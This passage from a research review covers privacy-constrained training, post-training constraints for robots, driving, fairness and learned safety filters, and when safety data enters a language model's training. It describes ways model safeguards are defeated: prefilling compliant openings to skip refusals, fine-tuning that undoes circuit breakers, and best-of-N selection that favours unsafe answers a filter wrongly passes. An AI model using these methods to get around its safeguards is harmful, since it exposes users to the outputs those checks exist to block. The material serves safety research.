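The same limit on each example's influence makes facts harder to learn. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many.

A model that has not learned a fact could simply leave it out. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models more often state something false instead. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles on given titles, split each result into single claims and used another language model to check the claims against the real article. These are the average shares of supported claims:

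| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 49.4% | 50.3% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights | 27.7% | 39.1% |

Gemma 3 is the same size as VaultGemma but has a different recipe, and Gemma 2 used the same mixture of training data but has twice as many weights, so neither is an exact match. Both perform much better than VaultGemma, so privacy probably accounts for much of the difference. On science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though it had probably trained on them and they were written after GPT-2's training ended.

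Private fine-tuning had a smaller effect. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles newer than its pretraining data. On the AI articles, the share of supported claims rose from 32.9% to 37.7% without privacy. With privacy, it rose to only 33.8% at a privacy budget of 16 and fell to 31.6% at a budget of 8. Fine-tuning did not noticeably degrade what GPT-J had learned in pretraining.

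The automated checker often disagreed with human judges about whether the source supported a claim, but the judges also rated the model trained without the privacy guarantee higher. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, would not have revealed the problem, because the private models often had better perplexity on topics where they made more factual errors.

Ramesh and colleagues link the errors to how private fine-tuning spread the probability of the next token over more candidates, which makes wrong names and dates more likely. They also added made-up facts to GPT-2's training data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At a privacy budget of 30, it learned a fact only if it appeared 60 times per pass, and at 13 or below it didn't learn even those facts.

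Those thresholds probably don't carry over to large training runs. VaultGemma was trained with a stricter privacy budget than any in that experiment and still beat GPT-2 on general knowledge. Training on a huge dataset can meet the same budget with much less noise, so the budget alone doesn't determine how often a fact must appear for the model to learn it.

### Warm starting from public data

Developers can avoid much of the noise by pretraining on public data without privacy, then fine-tuning privately on the sensitive data. Pretraining this way helps far more under a privacy guarantee than in ordinary training. At a privacy budget of 8, De and colleagues reached 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet from random weights. A larger model pretrained on 4 billion of Google's labelled images reached 86.7% at the same budget, and 83.8% at a budget of 0.5. Fine-tuning that model without privacy gave 88.5%,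 less than two points above the private result at a budget of 8.

This is probably because a pretrained model already has most of the features it needs, so it can reach a good result in the limited number of noisy training rounds that the privacy budget allows.

The objection is that the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) describes a company that privately fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages and advertises the result as private. GPT-2 can complete a real man's phone number, which he had put in a report to the government. The company could correctly reply that its guarantee never applied to that number, but that would hardly satisfy him. People post information for one purpose without agreeing to every other use, and some of what is online was never meant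 to be public.

Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the accuracy figures apply to sensitive data. All ten CIFAR-10 classes also appear in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet has little left to learn from CIFAR-10. CLIP classified 96.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without training on that dataset. Medical records may be much less like the data on the public web. The researchers cite later work with good results on chest X-rays, but it didn't include a model trained privately from scratch for comparison, so it's unclear how much the pretraining helped. They add that the most successful models are too large for personal devices, so users have to send their data to a cloud service.

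A model pretrained with a privacy guarantee can still leak data from ordinary fine-tuning, because the guarantee covers only the pretraining data. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning without privacy, the privately pretrained model VaultGemma revealed 45.8% of those that appeared 50 times. A developer therefore has to apply the privacy constraint at every stage that uses sensitive data.

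When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned privately with a privacy budget of 5, none of their four models revealed any planted item. But on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, adding noise to clipping lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 80.7% to 47.4%. They used batches of 64 throughout to keep the comparison even, but private training needs much larger batches, so better settings would probably have made the drop smaller.

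### Augmentation before clipping

Data augmentation also had to change. De and colleagues found in 2022 that the usual method, which trains on one randomly altered copy of each picture per round, made private classifiers worse on both training and held-out pictures. They believe the random alterations make the gradients more variable, so the model needs more rounds, but the privacy budget limits how many it can have.

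Using several copies of each picture would make the gradients steadier. But if the algorithm clips every copy's gradient separately, one picture can affect the total several times over, and the privacy cost rises with the number of copies. De and colleagues instead averaged the gradients of all K copies before clipping:

contribution of one picture = clip[ (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K ]

The length of this contribution is still at most 1, so the extra copies require more compute but don't weaken the privacy guarantee. With 16 copies, accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images rose from 71.2% to 78.4% at a privacy budget of 8.

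Two other standard remedies for overfitting, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), still lowered accuracy on both training and held-out pictures, so De and colleagues left them out. Weight averaging helped, as it had in adversarial training, raising accuracy to 79.7%. It uses no additional privacy budget because the guarantee already covers every intermediate version of the model.

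## Constraints added after training: control limits, fairness thresholds and learned filters

A developer cannot add a privacy guarantee to a finished model, but can add other constraints after training. If the developer can write such a constraint as a formula and check every output against it, the model can often keep nearly all of its ability. The best examples come from robots and vehicles.

### Driving policies with explicit limits

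In self-play, many copies of a driving policy share simulated roads and learn by trial and error. The resulting policies can drive very well, but they are neural networks, so their behavior is hard to verify. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) added explicit limits to two such policies, one small and one large, after training. The large policy had a bigger network and had trained for about seven times as many steps.

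They kept most of each network but replaced its output layer with a planner. Ten times a second, the planner plans a path for the next second, choosing the steering and acceleration that best match the network's targets within the limits, and carries out only the first step. The limits are straight lines along the road edges and ellipses around the four nearest vehicles.

The new policy (the student) then learned from the original policy (the teacher) by distillation. The teacher drove at first. The student later took over, and the teacher supplied the action it would have taken in each situation, including those caused by the student's mistakes.

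The failure rate is the collision rate plus the rate of leaving the road. The plain student has an ordinary output layer and no limits. None of the policies had trained on the Waymo scenes.

| Policy | CARLA | nuPlan | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, teacher | 24.5% | 18.1% | 29.8% |
| Small, plain student | 22.6% | 20.5% | 29.9% |
| Small, constrained student | 18.0% | 18.0% | 26.1% |
| Large, teacher | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.9% |
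| Large, plain student | 5.0% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Large, constrained student | 5.3% | 3.5% | 4.6% |

Policies of the same size reached similar numbers of goals, so the constrained students did not become safer by driving less. Another student, with the planner but no limits, did about as well as the plain student, which suggests the improvement came from the limits. The student figures are averages over nine training runs, but each teacher is a single policy, so small differences between a student and a teacher may be due to chance.

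The limits helped the small policy most on CARLA and the large policy most on the unfamiliar Waymo scenes, where the large policy's rate of leaving the road fell from 3.5% to 2.5%. Better capability training helped far more, since the large teacher's failure rate on CARLA was about a fifth of the small teacher's. Adding the limits to the large policy took 2.0 to 3.3 hours on one graphics processor, while training its teacher took 11.4 hours.

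However, the limits had to be present during distillation. In a preliminary test, a large student with the planner but no limits failed 4.5% of the time. Adding the road limits only at test time raised this to 13.5%, and adding the vehicle limits as well raised it to 30.7%. A student trained with both sets of limits failed 5.0% of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Even training with the limits took several attempts. Sometimes no path satisfies every limit, for example just before an unavoidable crash, so the planner may exceed a limit by an amount s at a price:

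minimise (weighted distance from the network's targets) + price × s

The penalty for breaking a limit must be higher than the limit's Lagrange multiplier, or the planner will sometimes break the limit when it could have kept to it. The multiplier here measures how much the first term would fall if the limit were slightly looser. In an early version the penalty was 100, but the network learned weights for its own targets that added up to about 825. Breaking a limit was then often penalized less than missing a target, and the failure rate was 11.0%. Hartmann and Naghizadeh fixed the sum of the weights so that the network could no longer outweigh the penalty but could give some moments in the plan more importance than others.

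The limits also depend on accurate data about road edges and vehicles, which the simulator supplied exactly but a real car would have to estimate from its sensors. The planner models other vehicles as holding their speed and direction, and its ellipses cover crossing traffic only approximately. A plan can therefore satisfy every limit and still end in a collision.

### Robot arms and joint limits

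In *ActSafeGuard*, Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training only on safe examples makes explicit limits unnecessary. They used two robot models, π0.5 and Fast-WAM, on four simulated two-armed tasks such as lifting a pot and hanging up a mug. They set each joint's limits from the lowest and highest positions in the demonstrations, so every demonstration was within the limits.

After fine-tuning on these demonstrations, π0.5 stayed within the position limits in only 51.4% of steps and Fast-WAM in 23.0%. When joint speed was also limited, the figures fell to 48.1% and 20.0%. The limits left no margin beyond the demonstrations, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation, and many of the violations may have been harmless. Still, fine-tuning on compliant demonstrations clearly did not teach the models to stay within the limits.

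ActSafeGuard enforces the limits inside the model. Both models produce a movement by starting from random numbers and changing them in 10 or 20 small steps until they form a sequence of joint positions. The method starts from numbers within the limits and checks each step. If x is the current point and d is the proposed change, it calculates α, the fraction of d that would just reach the nearest limit, and applies:

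new x = x + min(1, α) × d

Suppose a joint is at 0.8, its limit is 1.0 and the proposed change is 0.5. Then the scaling factor α is 0.4, so the joint moves by 0.2 and stops at the limit. The other joints in the same calculation also make 40% of their proposed changes, which preserves the direction of the movement. Every step ends within the limits, so the final movement does too.

Ma and colleagues compared this with two corrections applied only when the trained model is in use. Projection moves the numbers back inside the limits after each small step, and clipping does so once the movement is complete. All three methods kept the robot within the limits in 100% of steps. These are the task success rates, averaged over the four tasks and both sets of limits:

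| Method | π0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| Projection | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| Clipping | 77.0% | 80.6% |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.9% | 82.5% |

Full compliance therefore reduced task success little, if at all. Ma and colleagues emphasise ActSafeGuard's lead over the other corrections, but each task had only 100 trials per setting, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. The clipping result is at least as relevant to adding safety later, because clipping requires no retraining and models with it still performed nearly as well as the unconstrained ones.

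Clipping probably worked because the limits came from the demonstrations, so most corrections were small. In the driving experiments, a limit could cut across the path that the teacher would have taken. A policy trained without limits had never learned what to do when that happened.

A model trained with enforcement has to learn from the corrections. When ActSafeGuard shortens a step to the limit, proposing a longer step in the same direction changes nothing, so training can improve the result only by changing the direction. When Ma and colleagues removed this information from training but kept the enforcement, success at placing a shoe under both position and speed limits fell from 98% to 3%, although every step still complied. On an easier task with only position limits, success fell from 97% to 95%.

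They also tested the method on a real robot that had to guide a ball along a track inside an L-shaped corridor. ActSafeGuard succeeded in all five attempts and stayed in the corridor, while the unconstrained model succeeded in four and left the corridor at least once.

### Fairness thresholds

A bank might use a model that gives each loan applicant a score and approves those above a threshold. Even an accurate model can make more mistakes about one group than another. One common fairness constraint, called equalised odds or error-rate parity, requires two rates to match across groups:

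share approved among people who would repay

share approved among people who would not repay

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Hardt, Price and Srebro, proposed meeting this constraint through post-processing, which leaves the training process unchanged. The developer takes the finished model's scores and chooses a separate threshold for each group. Meeting the constraint exactly can require making some decisions at random, as with the mixed policy needed to meet an average cost limit.

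Hundreds of later papers proposed to improve on post-processing by changing the data or the training. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested that claim by training about 11,000 models on six datasets. Most of the data came from the US census and was used for tasks such as predicting income or health insurance coverage. For each dataset, they tried 20 combinations of model and fairness method, each with 50 settings.

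Earlier comparisons were often unfair to post-processing because they compared methods built on different underlying models and held post-processing to exact equality while the other methods only came close. Cruz and Hardt wrote a version of post-processing that allows a chosen amount of inequality, so they could compare all the methods at the same level of inequality. They also reversed the fairness step in every model by choosing the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, which showed how good each model's underlying scores were.

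On every dataset, adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model matched or beat all the other methods, at every level of inequality. This is the clearest support for adding a constraint after training, but on three of the five census tasks, the model with the best underlying scores had used a fairness method before or during training. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods may produce better scores because they use more computation. One of them took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

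Adjusting a classifier after training can also fail completely. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) proves this with a small example. Suppose half of all loan applicants would repay. Group membership correctly predicts whether an applicant would repay in 95% of cases, and one other piece of information, such as past payments, does so in 90%. The most accurate yes-or-no classifier uses only group membership and is wrong 5% of the time.

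This classifier approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, which is as discriminatory as possible. Post-processing uses only the classifier's answer and the group, which here carry the same information. It can therefore equalise the error rates only by treating everyone alike, and it is then wrong half the time. A classifier that used past payments from the start would have equal error rates in both groups and be wrong only 10% of the time.

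The failure occurs because the finished classifier has discarded the information that the constraint needs. The best possible estimate of each applicant's probability of repaying would still reflect past payments, so post-processing it would work. But Woodworth and colleagues show that even a model trained to estimate probabilities can fail if its form is restricted. In the same example, a model allowed only one input uses the applicant's group. After correction, its average squared error is 0.25, no better than guessing, while a fair one-input model has an error of at most 0.09.

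Cruz and Hardt found no such failure in their data. They think their models for tabular data estimate probabilities almost as well as possible, and post-processing is close to optimal when that is true. They did not test images or text. Hardt helped invent post-processing, so he had some stake in the result, but Srebro, another of its inventors, helped prove that it can fail.

In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) extend the theory to many definitions of fairness, including ones that measure how much each decision helps or harms people. They prove that the best trade-offs between fairness and performance always come from separate thresholds for each group, whether the developer intervenes before, during or after training. A developer with accurate probabilities can therefore add the constraint after training without loss. Under some definitions, though, the best rule for one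 group selects the people with the lowest probability of success, which satisfies the formula but may not be what anyone meant by fairness.

### Robot filters learned from images

Some failures are easy to recognise but hard to express as a formula, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bag. Researchers train a safety filter for these failures. A learned model of the robot's surroundings turns camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. The filter uses them to estimate whether the robot can still avoid failure after its next action. If not, a backup policy takes over.

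*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify a constraint after training by supplying a picture of what the robot should avoid. Its filter measures how similar a predicted situation is to that picture. The researchers use labelled examples to set the similarity threshold so that the filter catches a chosen share of failures, such as 90%.

That statistical guarantee covers only the similarity measure. The filter's decision also depends on its estimate of whether the robot can still avoid the failure, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that this estimate has only small errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) acknowledges that such a filter cannot guarantee safety in all cases. Given an unfamiliar image, it may act at random or make a dangerous situation worse. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes how the learned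 model can also predict a harmless result for an unsafe action, and the filter then intervenes too late.

A filter can also fail the way post-processing did in the loan example. If the list of numbers leaves out a detail that matters for safety, a safe and an unsafe situation may look identical, and the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compared three designs. The design that processed the pictures separately for safety refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals. What a capable model has already learned may therefore be a poor basis for a safety filter.

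### Best-of-N sampling with a learned filter

In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N answers to the same prompt from a language model, scores each with a reward model trained to predict quality, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Raising N is a form of run-time scaling. To add safety, the developer first discards every answer that a learned safety filter rejects.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that drawing more answers (a larger N) can make this system less safe. The filter mistakenly passes a few unsafe answers. If the reward model gives some of them very high scores, a larger N makes it more likely that one of them is selected.

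Their theorem concerns the upper tails of the scores, meaning how common extremely high scores are. For any score t, let a be the chance that a newly drawn answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b be the same chance for an unsafe answer. Among N answers, the expected numbers above t are N × a and N × b. Suppose t can rise with N so that:

N × a approaches 0, while N × b grows without limit

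The chance that the system chooses an unsafe answer then approaches 1, because almost certainly no safe answer reaches such a score, but many unsafe ones do.

In a constructed example, 1% of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe. The scores of safe answers follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and those of unsafe answers follow one with mean 2. Counting only answers that pass, the two chances are:

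a = 0.99 × e^(−t)

b = 0.01 × e^(−t/2)

The second shrinks more slowly, so the unsafe answers have the heavier tail. The two are equal at a score of about 9.2, where each is roughly one in 10,000. With 10,000 answers, about one safe and one unsafe answer score that high, and the winner is about as likely to be unsafe as safe:

| Answers that pass the filter | Chance that the chosen answer is unsafe |
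|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 98% |

The theorem also has a version for a fixed N. The chosen answer is certain to be unsafe if no safe answer scores above t and at least one unsafe answer does. The chance of this is:

(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

With a million answers and t = 16, we expect 0.11 safe answers and 3.4 unsafe ones above t. The formula gives a lower bound of 86%, and the true figure is 98%.

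The filter is equally accurate in every row of the table, so its average error rate is a poor measure of the whole system's safety. If both kinds of answer had scores with a mean of 1, the chance of selecting an unsafe answer would stay at 1% for every N. If the safe answers had the heavier tail, it would fall towards zero. Wachi and colleagues prove that the problem can occur however small the average errors of the filter and the reward model are, although with smaller errors it takes more answers to appear.

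### From simulation to language models

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation. Of the simulated answers, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe answers were worth less, but their scores contained five times as much random error. As N rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of chosen answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true value of the chosen answer fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When both kinds of answer had the same amount of error, the unsafe share instead fell to zero by N = 32.

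They then drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard, a widely used safety model, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked them. A separate classifier judged which answers were unsafe, so its mistakes affect the figures. The share of selected answers judged unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. This increase is modest, and the rate is still far below the near certainty that the theorem predicts for unlimited N.

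Wachi and colleagues split the unsafe choices into two groups to find the cause. At N = 256, 1.6% of choices were unsafe because no safe answer had passed the filter, and 11.7% were unsafe because an unsafe answer scored higher than an available safe one. A larger N made safe answers easier to find, but the reward model more often gave an unsafe one the highest score.

Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, reversed the trend. With the same answers and filter, the share of unsafe choices fell to 6.8% at N = 256. Skywork gave its highest scores to safe answers more often than Beaver did. This result is the best evidence for the theory, because only the ranking changed. It also means a developer can make a system less safe by changing a part that has no safety role.

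With Beaver and a different safety filter, the share of unsafe choices rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. This increase was smaller than the one with Llama Guard, but its causes followed the same pattern.

### Limiting the search

The repair limits how strongly the system favours high scores. Instead of always keeping the top answer, it picks at random among those that pass, with a weight for each:

weight = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

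The developer chooses β, and the system sets λ so that the weights average 1. Suppose three answers pass with scores of 1, 2 and 4, and β is 1. Then λ is 1.5 and the weights are 0, 0.5 and 2.5. The system picks the top answer five times out of six and the middle one otherwise, whereas best-of-N always picks the top one.

The method also caps the scores. If the capped scores span a range R, no weight can exceed 1 + R/β. If R is 4 and β is 1, the share of unsafe answers can grow at most fivefold, however many answers the system draws. In the simulation, the share of unsafe choices stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N. At a β of 0.02, which allows much stronger selection, the share reached 15.2%.

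The limit on selection does not remove unsafe answers that have already passed the filter, and it can cause more of them to be chosen when the reward model ranks answers well. With the Skywork reward model at N = 256, the repaired method chose unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. A developer who doesn't know which way the tails differ can use the repair as a precaution, but it gives up some of the benefit of a good reward model.

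### Exact checks and safety proxies

Joint limits and best-of-N filters both act on a finished model's outputs, but further capability work affects them differently. If the system checks a joint limit exactly, the limit holds however strongly the model is optimised. A learned filter is a safety proxy, an approximate measure of the true requirement, and stronger optimisation can favour outputs that the filter wrongly accepts. When Wachi and colleagues removed the wrongly accepted answers from their simulation, the share of unsafe choices was zero at every N.

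Computer programs are an intermediate case. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that tests, which run a program on selected inputs, are less thorough than proof checkers and can accept faulty code. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examined how this affects repeated attempts at a programming problem, where each further attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass the tests. If a wrong program does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was zero for almost every model, meaning it would be better not to use the model at all.

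Reward models, like learned filters, are proxies. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-N accuracy first rises with N and then falls, even without a safety filter. Adding a filter therefore combines two proxies, and the most dangerous answers are those that exploit the errors of both.

The usefulness of an exact check depends on the limit it checks. ActSafeGuard's 100% figure refers to joint positions and speeds, not to whether the arm hits someone. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to specify the limits by hand. Where they can, adding a constraint after training can work well, provided the policy can still do its task within the limits.

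A developer using a safety proxy has to test the whole system with the same amount of search it will use in deployment. A filter tested on single answers may perform much worse when it screens 256 candidates for a reward model to choose from. The theorem covers only answers drawn independently and filtered once. Systems that revise their answers in response to the filter's scores might exploit its errors more, but Wachi and colleagues have not measured this.

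## Safety training before, during and after a language model's other training

Developers have no exact test for whether an answer is harmful, so they have to train a language model to refuse. They can include safety material in pretraining, mix it into later training on other skills, or add it at the end.

### Safety data at different points in pretraining

Sam and colleagues pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens and varied when they introduced safety data. This data included refusals and harmful web text that another model had rewritten to keep the facts and explain the danger. In one set of models, they also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages. The tag makes it possible to steer the finished model as it writes, by keeping several candidate continuations and dropping the half most likely to produce the tag next.

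The safety data was added at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text rated safe. Every model then went through the same instruction and safety tuning, and finally harmless fine-tuning on school mathematics.

Under ordinary sampling, the models that started on safety data at 20% or 60% were usually the safest, both before and after safety tuning. Before tuning, the model that saw only safe text was the least safe. After the mathematics training, a start at 20% worked best. With steering, a start at 0% was best in all three tests. But against attacks that compute a string of characters to add to the request, the steered models were much more robust with a start at 20% or 60%, and without steering the timing made no noticeable difference.

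Early safety data did not reduce ability. The average below covers seven tests, two of which the table also shows separately:

| Safety data enters | Average | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0% | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| At 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| At 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

More than half of the gap between the first and third rows comes from general knowledge, perhaps because the rewritten passages keep facts that safe text alone leaves out.

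Sam and colleagues suggest that a model absorbs safety data more deeply once it has learned general language and facts, but they did not test this. They have some evidence for their explanation of steering, which is that longer exposure strengthens the model's association between the tag and harmful text. When the tags were present from the start, a simple classifier using the model's internal activity could separate safe from harmful text more cleanly.

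The main weakness of the experiment is that starting safety training earlier also meant using more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. But it could still be part of the explanation, and only an experiment that held the quantity fixed would separate its effect from the effect of timing. Also, none of their models was trained the way most developers train theirs, with pretraining on unfiltered text and safety left to the end.

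### Unfiltered pretraining with safety at the end

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Safety Pretraining*. Their team overlaps with Sam's, and they used models of the same size. They pretrained one model on raw web text and then gave it the same safety tuning as the others, to see what that tuning can achieve by itself.

Before any tuning, the attack success rate was 44% for the raw-text model and 11% for the model trained on the full set of safety data. After safety tuning, all the models looked about equally safe. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics data, the two models' rates rose to 38.8% and 8.4% respectively. The raw-text model's rate after safety tuning is unclear, because the paper describes it as near zero but also says that the mathematics training nearly quadrupled it, which implies about 10%.

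Maini and colleagues added the safety data in steps and measured attack success after the mathematics training:

| Pretraining data | Attack success | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The moral education data consists of articles that explain why harmful acts are wrong. Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest gain, but by their figures it lowered attack success by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten text. Adding the warning tags as well lowered the rate to about 8%.

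When they added the tags only in the final tuning, attack success after the mathematics training was about 30%, nearly four times the rate with tags in pretraining. This is good evidence that the same technique works better early, although pretraining also has room for far more tagged text. The rewritten passages alone came to about 100 billion tokens, many times more than any safety tuning set. So the comparison shows that a large amount of early safety data works better than a small amount of late data, but not how well a large amount of late data would work.

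### Removing dangerous knowledge

Maini and colleagues found that filtering out harmful text made their model less safe. They think a model trained without harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had much more success with filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, but they were trying to remove knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and filtered out text on biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The test questions covered harmless facts that stand in for the dangerous ones. The researchers saw no loss of ability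 on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering a model's training data with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal activity on a forbidden topic. The two methods worked about equally well before anyone tampered with the models. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the material the filter had removed. According to O'Brien and colleagues, attackers can consistently undo existing tamper-resistant methods within several hundred steps.

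They concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since their own attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect the shortage of good data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker, because the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Besides filtering, they tried adding documents with false biology to the training data, but this gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the forbidden subject.

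The filtered models still answered dangerous questions well when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking, a late safeguard, largely prevented this, so the best defence combined an early method with a late one. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

O'Brien and colleagues explain their success and Maini's failure by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A technical fact appears in relatively few documents, and a model that isn't trained on them can't reproduce it. A tendency to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular document, so removing documents doesn't remove it. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits both results.

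They also tested models that Maini and colleagues had released. Variants of a filtered model did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several worked examples could still break their safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless mathematics is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that late safety training is fragile because it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. An answer that begins with "I can't" will most likely continue as a refusal, but one that begins with "Sure, here is" will most likely give the user what they asked for, because safety tuning contains few examples of answers that start to comply and then refuse.

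An attacker who can write the start of the answer can therefore skip the refusal. Shallow refusals would also explain why fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe. Nearly every answer in such data begins by complying, so training on it makes compliant openings more likely. In a constructed example, a model begins 95% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and later training reduces this to 60%. Attack success rises from 5% to 40% without any change in the model's knowledge.

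Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, looked for this pattern in Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model. They gave one copy of the model a safety instruction and compared its token probabilities with those of the plain model on 500 harmful requests. The probabilities differed most within the first 10 tokens and much less after the 30th. The differences were especially large at words such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that open a structured answer. The comparison shows where a safety instruction changes the model's behaviour, which is not quite the same as where training changes it.

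### The safety tax

*Safety Tax* (2025) studied what happens when developers first train a model to reason at length and then train it for safety. Reasoning training raised ability but weakened safety, and the later safety training restored safety at some cost in reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives the cost a formal definition. If J is the model's score on reasoning tests, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards, then:

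safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ), or zero if the score did not fall

The idea that safety training can weaken other capabilities is older than reasoning models. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work had found that training on human preferences could weaken translation and reading comprehension. Figures from Fu and colleagues suggest that this loss is avoidable, although the survey defines it as inevitable.

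They gave five reasoning models safety training in three ways. SafeChain trains on safe answers written by a much larger model. ThinkSafe trains on safe answers that the model itself wrote in advance. OPSA, their own method, corrects the model while it is writing. Each cell below gives the average score on five mathematics, science and programming tests, followed by the average share of harmful replies on three safety tests:

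| Model | Before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7% / 65.9% | 39.1% / 46.7% | 44.3% / 19.0% | 48.0% / 15.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4% / 49.2% | 66.3% / 40.5% | 67.8% / 13.8% | 72.0% / 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% / 27.3% | 84.3% / 34.0% | 83.3% / 1.1% | 86.6% / 1.9% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 61.2% / 73.3% | 59.8% / 51.1% | 57.6% / 42.0% | 60.9% / 32.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 73.0% / 54.8% | 69.5% / 34.4% | 71.1% / 10.0% | 71.8% / 8.8% |

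The loss in ability ranges from 12.7 points, for the smallest model with SafeChain, to nothing. For Qwen3-8B it was less than a point with any of the three methods, and ThinkSafe still cut that model's harmful replies from 27.3% to 1.1%. So adding safety late can leave ability nearly unchanged, at least for a model of that size and on these tests. SafeChain lowered ability in most cases and even made Qwen3-8B less safe, much like the refusals that student models copied from o1-mini.

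### Correcting a model's own answers

OPSA is a form of on-policy self-distillation. As in Qin and colleagues' multilingual method, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that also reads an instruction. The student writes the answers during training. For a harmful prompt the instruction encourages refusal, and for a harmless one it encourages a helpful answer. Training then reduces the following sum:

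loss = sum over the student's tokens of D(teacher's probabilities, student's probabilities)

D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match, so training changes almost nothing where the teacher and student already agree. Training on a finished answer is less selective because every token counts equally. In a 500-token answer, the first 10 tokens make up 2% of the loss, and the other 98% mainly teaches the model to imitate a particular piece of writing. Fu and colleagues blame part of the safety tax on this.

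The method depends on a good instruction. The researchers wrote 30 candidates and measured how often each one turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones. In tests with three instructions, that share ranged from 9% to 78%, and the higher the share, the fewer harmful replies the model gave after training.

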